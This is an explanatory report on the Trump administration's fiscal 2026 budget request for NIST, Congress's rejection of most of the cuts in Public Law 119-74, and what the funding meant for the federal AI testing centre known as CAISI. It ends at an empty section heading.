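# The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget request for NIST and its effect on AI safety work

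## How NIST is funded and where its AI safety work sits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement laboratory. It has campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. Since late 2023 it has also housed the small federal centre that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May and June 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, to $831.9 million, for fiscal year 2026 (October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026). Congress rejected most of the cut in a January 2026 law. Whether the request or the law affected AI safety work depends on how NIST gets its money and how that money reaches CAISI.

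### Three accounts, and the trouble with earmarks

Congress founded NIST as the National Bureau of Standards, under its constitutional power to fix weights and measures, and renamed it in 1988. NIST is not a regulator. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) describes work ranging from atomic clocks, whose time service answers about 40 billion automated requests a day, to building codes, chemical reference materials and encryption standards. One of its six laboratories, the Information Technology Laboratory, had an AI programme before the AI Safety Institute existed and still has one.

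NIST gets its money through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the research account, pays for the laboratories and for the testing and standards work on AI. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers. It provides $175 million a year for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of 51 advice centres for small firms, and $37 million for a programme of manufacturing research institutes. Construction of Research Facilities covers buildings and repairs.

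These totals include earmarks, which are funds that Congress routes through NIST to named outside projects and that NIST cannot spend on its own work. In fiscal year 2024 the research account grew from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million because earmarks rose. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), slides from the agency's programme coordination office, shows that earmarks went from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, while the money for NIST's own science fell from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. According to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024), NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a hearing in May 2024 that the year's cuts had led to a hiring freeze. NIST had also let go students and postdocs who were working on electric-vehicle, clinical and biological standards.

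Earmarks also distort comparisons with a President's request, because the requests for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 contained none. President Biden's fiscal 2025 request would have cut NIST's total by $128.8 million from the level then in force, but raised the research account, excluding earmarks, by $84.5 million. By contrast, most of the large headline increase in the fiscal 2026 law consists of earmarks, as figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) show.

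So the figure to watch is the research account minus earmarks, or laboratory funding. (The label is a little loose, since the sum also covers some central services and standards coordination, but NIST uses it in its own charts.)

| Millions of dollars | FY2023 law | FY2024 law | FY2025 request (Biden) | FY2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funding | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 | 857.2 |
| Research earmarks | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 | 0 |
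| Industrial services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction and repairs | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 | 87.8 |
| Construction earmarks | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,156.9 |

### From request to spending plan

Work on a budget starts more than a year before the fiscal year begins. NIST sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends its version to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and OMB sends back its decisions. The President then sends the request to Congress. The request has no legal force, and Congress may ignore any part of it.

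The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own Commerce, Justice, Science bill. It funds NIST along with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the FBI, so NIST competes with those agencies for money. Each bill comes with a committee report, in which members tell agencies how they want each account divided. The committees' bills and reports are bargaining positions until the two chambers agree on one text and the President signs it.

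Congress often misses the October 1 deadline for passing spending bills. It then passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. Most last for weeks or months, but one can cover the whole year, in which case programmes do not receive the increases proposed for them.

A final appropriations law fixes the total for each account. The explanatory statement, which the committees publish alongside the law, divides those totals further. It often uses the phrase "no less than" to set a minimum for spending on some purpose, and "up to" to set only a maximum, so an agency that spends nothing on an "up to" item has still complied.

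Such phrases are legally binding in the law itself but weaker in the explanatory statement. Congress does try to give the statement weight. Under Section 4 of the fiscal 2024 act, as the Congressional Record (2024) summarises it, the statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement from a House–Senate conference, which is the most authoritative kind of congressional guidance. But the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, instructions in committee reports and similar texts do not legally bind the agency. Agencies mostly follow them anyway, since the same committees write next year's bill. An "up to" amount in an explanatory statement is therefore about the weakest provision Congress can make while still naming a figure.

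After an appropriations law is signed, NIST still needs an approved spending plan before it can fund particular projects. NIST drafts the plan, Commerce and OMB review it, and Congress approves it (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). The review gives an administration another chance to shape the spending after Congress has rejected its request. The review is also slow. At the end of March 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's plan for that year as still under review in the executive branch.

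### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, the same week that President Biden signed his executive order on AI and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models. It would also write standards for authenticating AI-generated content and give researchers environments for evaluating new risks.

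The institute took most of a year to get going. By May 2024 it had a leadership team, a presence in the San Francisco area for recruiting, and a strategy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced the strategy, which aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and coordinate institutions in the field, including sister institutes in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore. That July, NIST released the institute's first draft guidance for AI developers. By the first anniversary of the executive order, the department counted about 280 members in an AI safety consortium it had set up.

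The most important step came on August 29, 2024, with the agreements described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Its staff could then study the models' capabilities, research ways to reduce the risks, and send the companies suggestions. The arrangement was voluntary, and the institute had no power to demand a model or delay a release.

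On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. His stated reason, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This was an odd description of the institute, which had issued no regulations and whose guidance was optional. But the statement made it clear enough that the department wanted a body that would help American AI companies compete and would look at risks mainly in terms of national security.

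The new list of tasks confirms this, though it also keeps much of the old work. CAISI is still part of NIST, and it still makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models and writes guidelines. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list no longer includes authentication of AI-generated content. It also omits bias, which NIST's fiscal 2025 request had named alongside safety and security as something to test for. Lutnick added assessments of adversaries' AI systems, including searches for hidden backdoors, and studies of the state of international competition. He also gave CAISI the diplomatic job, which the old institute never had, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

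Most of the work has stayed the same under the new name, including tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. It also reported that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. By November 2026 the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It was called CAISI throughout the fight over the fiscal 2026 budget.

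A press release could twice redefine the centre because no statute created it. It grew out of an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it survived because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee was only beginning to advance a bill that would put the centre into law. Until such a law passes, a Commerce Secretary can reshape or close the centre without a vote in Congress.

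The centre has no budget line of its own. Its money comes from NIST's research account, where it competes for funding with work on atomic clocks and fire research. NIST decides the amount, within any guidance Congress has given.

### The money before the 2025 request

The institute had no appropriation when it launched. In January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million, which they understood NIST would use to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and fund joint research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In March Congress provided "up to $10 million" in the fiscal 2024 package. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, presented it as a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*.

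In his June 2024 slides, Szakal described the $10 million as a "reprogramming" of NIST's base research funds. Congress let NIST move about 1.2 per cent of its laboratory funding from other work to AI safety, but added no laboratory funding for the institute, in a year when that funding was already falling by $33.3 million.

The Biden administration sent Congress its fiscal year 2025 request in March 2024. NIST's submission requested an increase of $47.7 million, from $35.0 million to $82.7 million, for the institute and NIST's wider AI research, testing and standards combined. NIST gave no separate sum for the institute, and news coverage was imprecise about its share. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, for example, reported $50 million for the institute.

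The increase would have paid for 44 new positions, including 14 computer scientists and 10 social scientists, on top of the existing 28. Pay and benefits for the new staff came to less than $6 million, so the large majority of the money was for other costs. NIST planned to measure performance by the number of benchmarks it evaluated on newly developed AI testbeds. It expected to evaluate three in 2025, rising to 12 by 2029, if it received the increase, and none in any year otherwise.

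Axios reported that House Republicans wanted to cut NIST's budget by 6 per cent, and Locascio warned that things would be "very, very tough" without additional funding for the institute. But Senate appropriators backed NIST's request in full, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that was pressing for the money.

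Neither position became law. Congress never finished a regular bill for the year, and on March 15, 2025, President Trump signed a continuing resolution that ran to the end of September. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) reports that NIST's research account fell by $223 million and its construction account by $80 million, matching the previous year's earmarks. NIST's total therefore dropped by about a fifth, from $1,460.0 million to $1,156.9 million, while laboratory funding stayed at $857.2 million. Level funding was still tight, because NIST had estimated in early 2024 that the research account needed an extra $26.0 million to keep up with pay and prices.

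Neither the $47.7 million for AI nor the rest of the request was enacted, and the 2024 arrangement carried over. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) interprets the resolution as extending the fiscal 2024 funding structure, which would have let NIST keep drawing up to $10 million for the institute from its own base funding.

NIST's plans fit that reading. On June 11, 2025, eight days after Lutnick's announcement and with less than four months of the fiscal year left, Szakal reported that the agency planned to put $10.0 million of base research funds into AI and $8.0 million into quantum science. The AI money was for research, testing and evaluation methods, technical guidance and standards. Szakal did not name CAISI as the recipient, but the money was probably meant largely for it, because he had shown the same amount from the same source for the institute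 a year earlier. It is very unlikely to have been all that NIST spent on AI, since the agency had counted $35.0 million of AI work in its base in early 2024.

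## The request and the administration's case for it

The administration sent Congress a few lines on NIST's budget in an outline request on May 2, 2025, followed by a detailed submission from NIST in June. Both amount to a cut of $325 million from the fiscal 2025 level. The reasons for the cut in the two documents are quite different, and only the June submission shows which programmes would have lost the money.

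### The outline budget of May 2

The outline covered the whole government. In its cover letter, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (2025), proposed cutting non-defence spending by $163 billion, or 22.6 per cent, and raising defence spending by 13 per cent. He wrote that his staff had reviewed the 2025 budget line by line and had considered, for each programme, whether the work was needed at all and whether state or local governments could do it better.

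The table that followed had one row for NIST, which listed a $325 million reduction and gave a two-sentence explanation. The administration accused NIST of funding curricula "that advance a radical climate agenda". It also accused the agency's Circular Economy Program, which deals with the reuse of materials, of pushing "environmental alarmism" through university grants. The row did not divide the reduction among NIST's accounts or mention the manufacturing centres or AI.

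The White House proposed raising the budget of another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, by $122 million, or more than half, partly to counter threats from China. The bureau enforces export controls. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the White House also promised in a factsheet to maintain research funding for AI and quantum science "at key agencies". Axios noted that level funding is a cut after inflation, and that the proposal did not appear to address the AI Safety Institute, as the centre was still called in May.

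### $325 million or $628 million

In June, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $831.9 million and described this as a decrease of about $628 million, nearly double the White House's figure. The request had not changed, but the White House had measured the cut from fiscal year 2025, which makes it 28 per cent, while NIST measured it from fiscal year 2024, which makes it 43 per cent.

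Earmarks account for the whole difference. Congress put $303.1 million of them into NIST's 2024 budget and, as the American Ceramic Society noted, none into its 2025 budget. NIST still listed their removal among its proposed decreases, where it makes up almost half of the $628 million, even though that money was already gone. The 28 per cent figure is therefore the better measure of what the request would have cut from NIST. *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, also leaves earmarks out of its comparisons unless it notes otherwise.

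| Millions of dollars | FY2024 law | FY2025 law | FY2026 request | Change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | −150.0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | −175.0 |
| Manufacturing research institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Construction and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Earmarks | 303.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | −325.0 |

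More than half of the proposed $325 million cut would have come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The other $150 million would have come from laboratory funding, reducing it by 17.5 per cent. The laboratories themselves would have lost $125.5 million, standards coordination and special programmes $20.7 million, and central services $3.8 million.

Money for buildings would have stayed level at $87.8 million. Annual operating costs take $55.6 million of that, which would have left about $32 million for a repair backlog of more than $1.1 billion.

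### Posts and programmes

NIST proposed to cut 680 posts. Of these, 579 were in the research account (556 in the laboratories and 23 in standards coordination and special programmes), 97 were in the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and four were in construction. The research account would have shrunk by about a fifth, from 2,793 posts to 2,214.

NIST wrote that the reductions included the "strategic elimination of vacant positions", but it did not give the number of vacancies. Its staffing tables show that the research account paid for the equivalent of 2,650 full-time staff in 2024, 143 fewer than the number of posts. By that rough estimate, vacancies could have covered only about a quarter of the 579 reductions. More staff had left in 2025 by the time NIST wrote its request. Eliminating their posts would not have required new dismissals, but it would have stopped NIST from hiring replacements.

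The list of programmes that NIST planned to "reduce or eliminate" is long, and it gives no amounts for individual programmes:

- In manufacturing and materials, it covers systems integration, environmental measurement, data informatics, computational chemistry and materials science, magnetic materials, nanomaterials and nanoscale sensors.
- In fundamental measurement, it covers atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, biophysics and health science.
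- In communications and networks, it covers connected manufacturing systems, "transformational networks and services", smart infrastructure, and standards and testing for health IT.

NIST would also have scaled back the operation and development of instruments at its neutron research centre and ended some workforce training. It would have closed its greenhouse gas measurements programme and the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program, which promotes good management in American organisations.

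This list fits poorly with the explanation the White House gave in May. Only the greenhouse gas programme and environmental measurement have an obvious link to climate or the environment. The greenhouse gas programme shared a $20.7 million cut with Baldrige and other special programmes, and environmental measurement was one of more than a dozen items in the laboratories' $125.5 million cut. NIST's submission did not mention the Circular Economy Program. Climate work can account for only a small part of the $325 million.

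NIST wrote that spending on cybersecurity and privacy would fall in fiscal year 2026 because of "lower overall staffing levels from workforce changes in 2025". It gave the same reason for lower spending on health and biological measurements and on the resilience of buildings and infrastructure. NIST did not call cybersecurity a low priority or name any cybersecurity programme for closure. The staff losses in these areas had already happened, and NIST did not ask for money to reverse them.

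### The case for a smaller NIST

NIST's argument for the cuts was better than the one in the outline budget. For each of the three parts of the research account, it wrote that the reduction would allow it to "invest in efforts that align with mission priorities", and each time gave AI and quantum science as examples. An agency that has lost many of its staff cannot do everything it did before, and spreading the loss evenly would weaken every programme, including the important ones. Closing empty posts and ending less important programmes would let NIST protect its core measurement work and the technologies in which the United States most wants to lead.

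NIST also made a serious case against the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. It wrote that Congress had originally intended the programme's advice centres to support themselves, and that the programme "struggles to deliver meaningful and scaled solutions" to the problems of American manufacturing. Its submission listed recommendations that had not yet been carried out from two audits by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The 2023 audit called for better monitoring to prevent waste, and the 2024 audit found that NIST had overstated the programme's economic impact to Congress.

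The list of cuts supports the claim that AI was a priority, since it contains no programme that NIST described as AI work. NIST also planned to shrink its internal seed funding only outside "critical and emerging technology areas", which include AI. Lewis-Burke, a government-relations firm, concluded in June 2025 that AI and quantum science were among the top research priorities across the whole federal budget request and would generally escape major cuts.

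The administration also recommended several new tasks for CAISI in its national AI strategy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The White House published the strategy in July 2025, seven weeks after the Commerce Secretary renamed the centre. The tasks concerning foreign competitors were to study whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to help the intelligence agencies follow foreign AI projects that might affect national security.

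Other tasks were closer to the old institute's work. CAISI was to help write guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was also to work with developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models' national security risks, and with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of teams that respond to cyberattacks.

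The plan also gave CAISI a part in technical safety research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on understanding why a model produces a given output, keeping AI systems under control, and making them robust against deliberate attacks. CAISI was also to help organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. This is a substantial safety agenda, though the White House presented it mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for national security.

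### What the request offered AI

NIST's argument is weakest in its use of the word "invest", because the agency wrote "No increases requested" in the table where agencies list the increases they want. The research account would have shrunk by the full $150 million, so the savings from atomic spectroscopy would not have gone to AI. NIST could still have moved money to AI within the smaller total, but it did not propose a transfer or give any amount for AI.

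The White House published an amount almost a year later, after Congress had settled the 2026 budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) breaks down computing research by agency and subject. These are its figures for NIST:

| Millions of dollars | FY2024 | FY2025 (estimate) | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
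| AI research | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| AI-related work within other computing research | 10.6 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 92.8 | 84.0 | 82.4 |

The administration seems to have meant to protect AI work at NIST but not to expand it. Funding for AI research would have grown by $0.7 million, or 1.5 per cent, while total laboratory funding would have fallen by 17.5 per cent. Total AI funding, including AI-related work in other fields (mostly robotics), would have fallen slightly, from $55.5 million to $54.1 million.

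NIST still did better than most agencies. The request would have cut spending on dedicated AI research by about a fifth across the government and by a quarter at the National Science Foundation, from $549.4 million to $412.0 million. Those cuts are hard to reconcile with the promise in May to maintain AI research at key agencies.

For fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration requested $82.7 million and 44 new posts for AI at NIST. For 2026, the Trump administration requested a little over half that amount and no new posts, though the two documents may not count AI work in the same way.

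The cybersecurity figures fit NIST's explanation that staff losses caused the lower spending. Most of the decline, $8.8 million of $10.4 million, came between 2024 and 2025, before the request could have had any effect.

None of these figures shows what CAISI would have received. NIST's research chapter has a paragraph on AI that describes the kind of work the centre does, including tests and evaluations, technical guidelines and voluntary standards. But neither CAISI nor the AI Safety Institute is named there or anywhere else in the submission, including both organisation charts. The chapter on industrial services mentions AI only as one of the fields that manufacturing institutes might work on.

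The omission does not show that the administration planned to close the centre, because the centre is also missing from the chart that shows NIST as it was at the time, when the centre was operating. The renaming on June 3 may have come too late for NIST to use the new name, but that would not explain why the old one is absent. A year earlier, NIST had named the institute in its request and asked for money to expand it. In 2025, NIST left itself free to decide how much to give the centre, from a smaller account.

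The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy released after the budget request, recommended tasks for CAISI but could not appropriate money for them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also told NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruitment. The request then before Congress would have cut 579 positions from the account that pays CAISI's staff.

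## Why Congress rejected the cuts, and what it enacted

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025, but AIP reported that top appropriators in both parties disagreed with the deep cuts the President had requested. They and their allies defended NIST's budget with separate arguments for the manufacturing centres, American science and AI. Of the three, AI involved by far the least money.

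### The arguments against the cuts

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership had the broadest support. It has centres in all 50 states, so most members of Congress have constituents who benefit. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) credited the programme with helping small manufacturers and filling gaps in supply chains. In January 2026, negotiators said they were keeping the programme because of "strong bicameral and bipartisan Congressional support", as quoted by Skinner for SSTI, an organisation that promotes regional technology economies. That support shows the programme was popular, but it does not address auditors' earlier finding that NIST had overstated the programme's economic impact.

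In December 2025, 29 senators also wrote to Craig Burkhardt, the acting under secretary responsible for NIST, to ask why the agency was delaying or withholding money Congress had already approved for the centres, according to the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments. Their letter concerned help for manufacturers, not AI.

The arguments for funding science were mostly about competition with other countries, especially China. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the Republican chairs of both appropriations committees on the final bill. Tom Cole, the House chair, said it would support American research "to counter China's increasing investments in basic research and technology development". Susan Collins, the Senate chair, stressed competitiveness, exports and private investment. Both were describing the whole bill, not just NIST. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary,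 apparently by its Democratic members, condemned the plan to "slash NIST research and standards work by $150 million".

Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation led the campaign for NIST's AI work. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, which MacKenzie wrote for the group, mentions its 2025 coalition letter, signed by two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies. The companies' support is not very surprising, since CAISI tests their models by agreement and cannot regulate them. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced appropriators. The Senate committee made its own case for safety testing, which was more specific about the dangers than either chair's statement in January.

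### The Senate bill

*Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the Senate committee approved its bill on July 17, 2025, by 19 votes to 10. The bill would have given NIST $1,604.5 million, almost twice the request. The research account would have received $1,006.6 million, including earmarks.

Within that account, the committee gave CAISI $6 million and kept NIST's other AI research at its fiscal 2024 level. Congress had allowed the AI Safety Institute "up to" $10 million in 2024. The committee's figure was lower but firmer, because it was a stated amount and not a maximum.

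The committee directed NIST to prioritize testing AI capabilities that have "the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm". It named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern, and it asked for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The committee only "encourages" NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and to work towards doing so with companies during fiscal year 2026. The AI Safety Institute had signed agreements for such access with Anthropic and OpenAI a year earlier, so the committee was asking NIST to build on work it had already begun.

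In another instruction, concerning China, the committee told NIST to assess the capabilities and security risks of advanced models from foreign adversaries, compare them with American models, and track the computing power, data and algorithms behind them. The committee wanted regular unclassified assessments, which would have given the public some of the results.

Senators also supported work that the Commerce Secretary had left off CAISI's list of tasks in June. They backed a national database of AI-generated content and encouraged NIST to hold a prize competition within a year for new ways to identify such content. They gave both jobs to NIST and did not mention CAISI. NIST also had a project on screening orders for synthetic DNA to prevent AI-assisted misuse, and senators directed the agency to concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

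The committee rejected the White House's proposed cuts to climate work. It provided at least fiscal 2024 funding levels for research on the circular economy and for university grants on plastics and other materials. It also funded the greenhouse gas measurements programme that NIST had planned to close.

### The House bill

The House bill looked like another rejection of the request. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a House subcommittee had decided to "toss aside" the proposed cuts and raise NIST's budget by nearly $123 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the full committee took up the bill on September 10. Friedman (2025) reported in *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill* that the committee approved it 34 to 28.

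None of the increase was for NIST's laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* allocates $980.0 million to the research account, including $271.6 million for outside projects. That leaves $708.4 million for the laboratories, about $1 million more than the administration had requested and $148.7 million less than in fiscal year 2025. The committee rejected the closure of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership but accepted almost the whole cut to the laboratories.

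It did protect AI from that cut, by providing no less than the fiscal 2025 level for NIST's AI research. It also recommended "up to" $10 million for CAISI, under the heading "Evaluation of Chinese and U.S. AI Capabilities". The centre was to:

- measure leading Chinese models and compare them with American ones
- estimate how far apart the two countries were and what Chinese systems might be able to do in future
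- look for vulnerabilities in advanced models
- assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models to advance China's own AI.

NIST, which was planning to shrink, was also to tell three House committees within 90 days of the law's enactment what staff and resources it needed to evaluate Chinese models.

The House committee gave its $10 million a national security purpose, but it also wanted NIST to do general safety work. In a separate paragraph, it directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The same paragraph covers models' transparency, AI agents that test other AI systems, and the importance of testing before deployment.

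Both committees therefore supported AI testing, although they disagreed sharply about the NIST laboratories around it. The Senate emphasised catastrophic harm and the House emphasised China, but much of the technical work is the same, because a team that can measure whether an American model helps with a cyberattack can run the same test on a Chinese one.

### From the shutdown to Public Law 119-74

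Neither bill became law before the fiscal year began on October 1. The government shut down for 43 days, and Congress then passed a stopgap that lasted until January 30, 2026, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Negotiators worked through December and released an agreement on January 5.

Two days later the White House issued a statement supporting the bill, which gave NIST more than twice what the President had requested. The House passed it on January 8 by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate on January 15 by 82 to 15. President Trump signed it on January 23 as Public Law 119-74.

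These margins were much wider than the House committee's 34 to 28. Federal Budget IQ credits negotiations with the Senate for turning a House bill without bipartisan support into one that both parties could accept. Members also had practical reasons to vote for it. The alternative was probably another long continuing resolution, and the year-long one for 2025 had contained no earmarks. The new law's commerce, justice and science section had more than $1.7 billion in earmarks, nearly two-fifths of it through NIST.

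### The money for AI

The law itself does not specify an amount for AI at NIST. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets the research account at $1,249.2 million, reserves $405.3 million of it for earmarks, and mentions neither AI nor CAISI. The law does specify $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, so NIST is bound by that amount. It also includes the earmarks and prohibits transferring the research ones to any other purpose.

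In the explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, negotiators provided at least $55 million for NIST's "ongoing AI research and measurement science efforts". Up to $10 million is for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing".

The $10 million is most likely part of the $55 million, not an addition that would bring the total to $65 million. The phrase "up to $10,000,000 is to expand" reads like the second half of a sentence that divides a larger sum, as in "of which up to $10,000,000 is to expand". *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) also divides the money into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other AI research, but the article is weak support because it also calls the centre new.

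The passage on CAISI takes its amount and the words "up to" from the House committee's version, and its purpose from the Senate committee's. CAISI could therefore receive more than the Senate had offered, but the amount became a maximum. Negotiators replaced the House's focus on comparing Chinese and American models with the Senate's purpose, which is broad enough to cover almost anything the centre does.

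The $55 million was a minimum, but it was probably close to what NIST was already spending. The administration later estimated that NIST spent $55.5 million on AI research and related work in fiscal year 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same activities.

COSSA explains that directions in the House and Senate committee reports apply to the final agreement unless the explanatory statement provides otherwise. Nothing in the two AI passages quoted above does so, so the Senate's priority on catastrophic harm and the House's instruction on alignment and safety would still apply. The House's request for a report on staffing, due by late April 2026, would also stand. In Section 4 of the act, Congress (2026) gave the explanatory statement the same status as in 2024.

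### What the $1,847.1 million consists of

The enacted total was $1,847.1 million, $690.2 million more than in fiscal year 2025. These are the figures from NIST's own budget table, as Gates and Szakal presented it in March 2026, with the two kinds of earmarks combined:

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 law | FY2026 request | FY2026 law | Law compared with request | Law compared with FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
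| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | +136.7 | −13.3 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 | +175.0 | 0 |
| Manufacturing research institutes | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 | +40.2 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | +663.2 | +663.2 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | +1,015.2 | +690.2 |

(Some columns differ from their totals by $0.1 million because of rounding.)

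NIST's total funding rose by 60 per cent, to well above even the $1,627.3 million of fiscal year 2023, but its laboratory funding fell by 1.5 per cent. Earmarks make up $663.2 million of the total, or more than a third. Skinner counted about 250 of them for research, innovation and science education at universities and colleges. Most of the rest of the increase is for repairs and maintenance of NIST's own buildings, including the central utility plant in Gaithersburg.

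Congress still rejected about nine-tenths of the $150.0 million cut that the administration had requested for the laboratories. The Senate was probably mainly responsible, since the House committee had accepted nearly the whole cut. The final construction account also matches the Senate's figure.

Press and advocacy accounts of the law often failed to separate earmarks from the money for NIST's own research. MacKenzie welcomed a "major increase" for NIST, but only the total had one, not the money for its own research. Doubleday's *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* correctly put the research account $542 million above the request, but $405.3 million of that gap was earmarks. Federal Budget IQ gave the gap as $492 million, which does not match NIST's table. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* put NIST's total at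 $1.18 billion after an increase of $690 million. The $1.18 billion happens to match the total without earmarks, but the $690 million includes them.

### Limits on layoffs and reorganisation

Congress also tried to stop agencies from making the cuts it had just rejected. According to Federal Budget IQ, every agency in the bill must give 45 days' notice of layoffs, half what the Senate committee had wanted. Agencies may reorganise or move money between activities only under the procedures Congress has set, and they need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut a programme listed in the explanatory statement.

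The Senate committee said that, under its own bill, those procedures would require an agency to notify the committees at least 30 days before moving more than $500,000 or 5 per cent, whichever was less, from one programme to another. The agency would also have to give notice before creating an office, reorganising one or relocating staff. For transfers between accounts, the final law lets the Commerce Department move no more than 5 per cent out of any account and increase no account by more than 10 per cent.

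The requirement for committee approval has limited force. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override executive decisions without passing a law, and administrations have since treated such requirements mainly as a duty to notify the committees.

Agencies must also send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of enactment. The Senate committee had complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation "failed to provide substantive spending plans" in 2025. The deadline under the 2026 law was March 9, and NIST appears to have missed it, since its plan was still under review in late March.

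None of these rules requires NIST to keep a particular number of staff. The law does require the National Weather Service, another part of the Commerce Department, to "maintain staffing levels" sufficient to protect life and property, but it contains no equivalent requirement for NIST or CAISI. Giving notice of layoffs also does not replace people who have already left.

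## What the request and the final budget meant for AI safety work

Congress did not enact the request, so it took no money from CAISI. The request could still have shown what the administration intended for the centre, and NIST lost staff in 2025 regardless of what Congress decided. The best evidence on both the administration's intentions and the staff losses is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, from spring 2026. It names CAISI, gives an amount for it, and includes staff and spending figures for NIST's whole AI programme.

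### Did the request threaten the centre?

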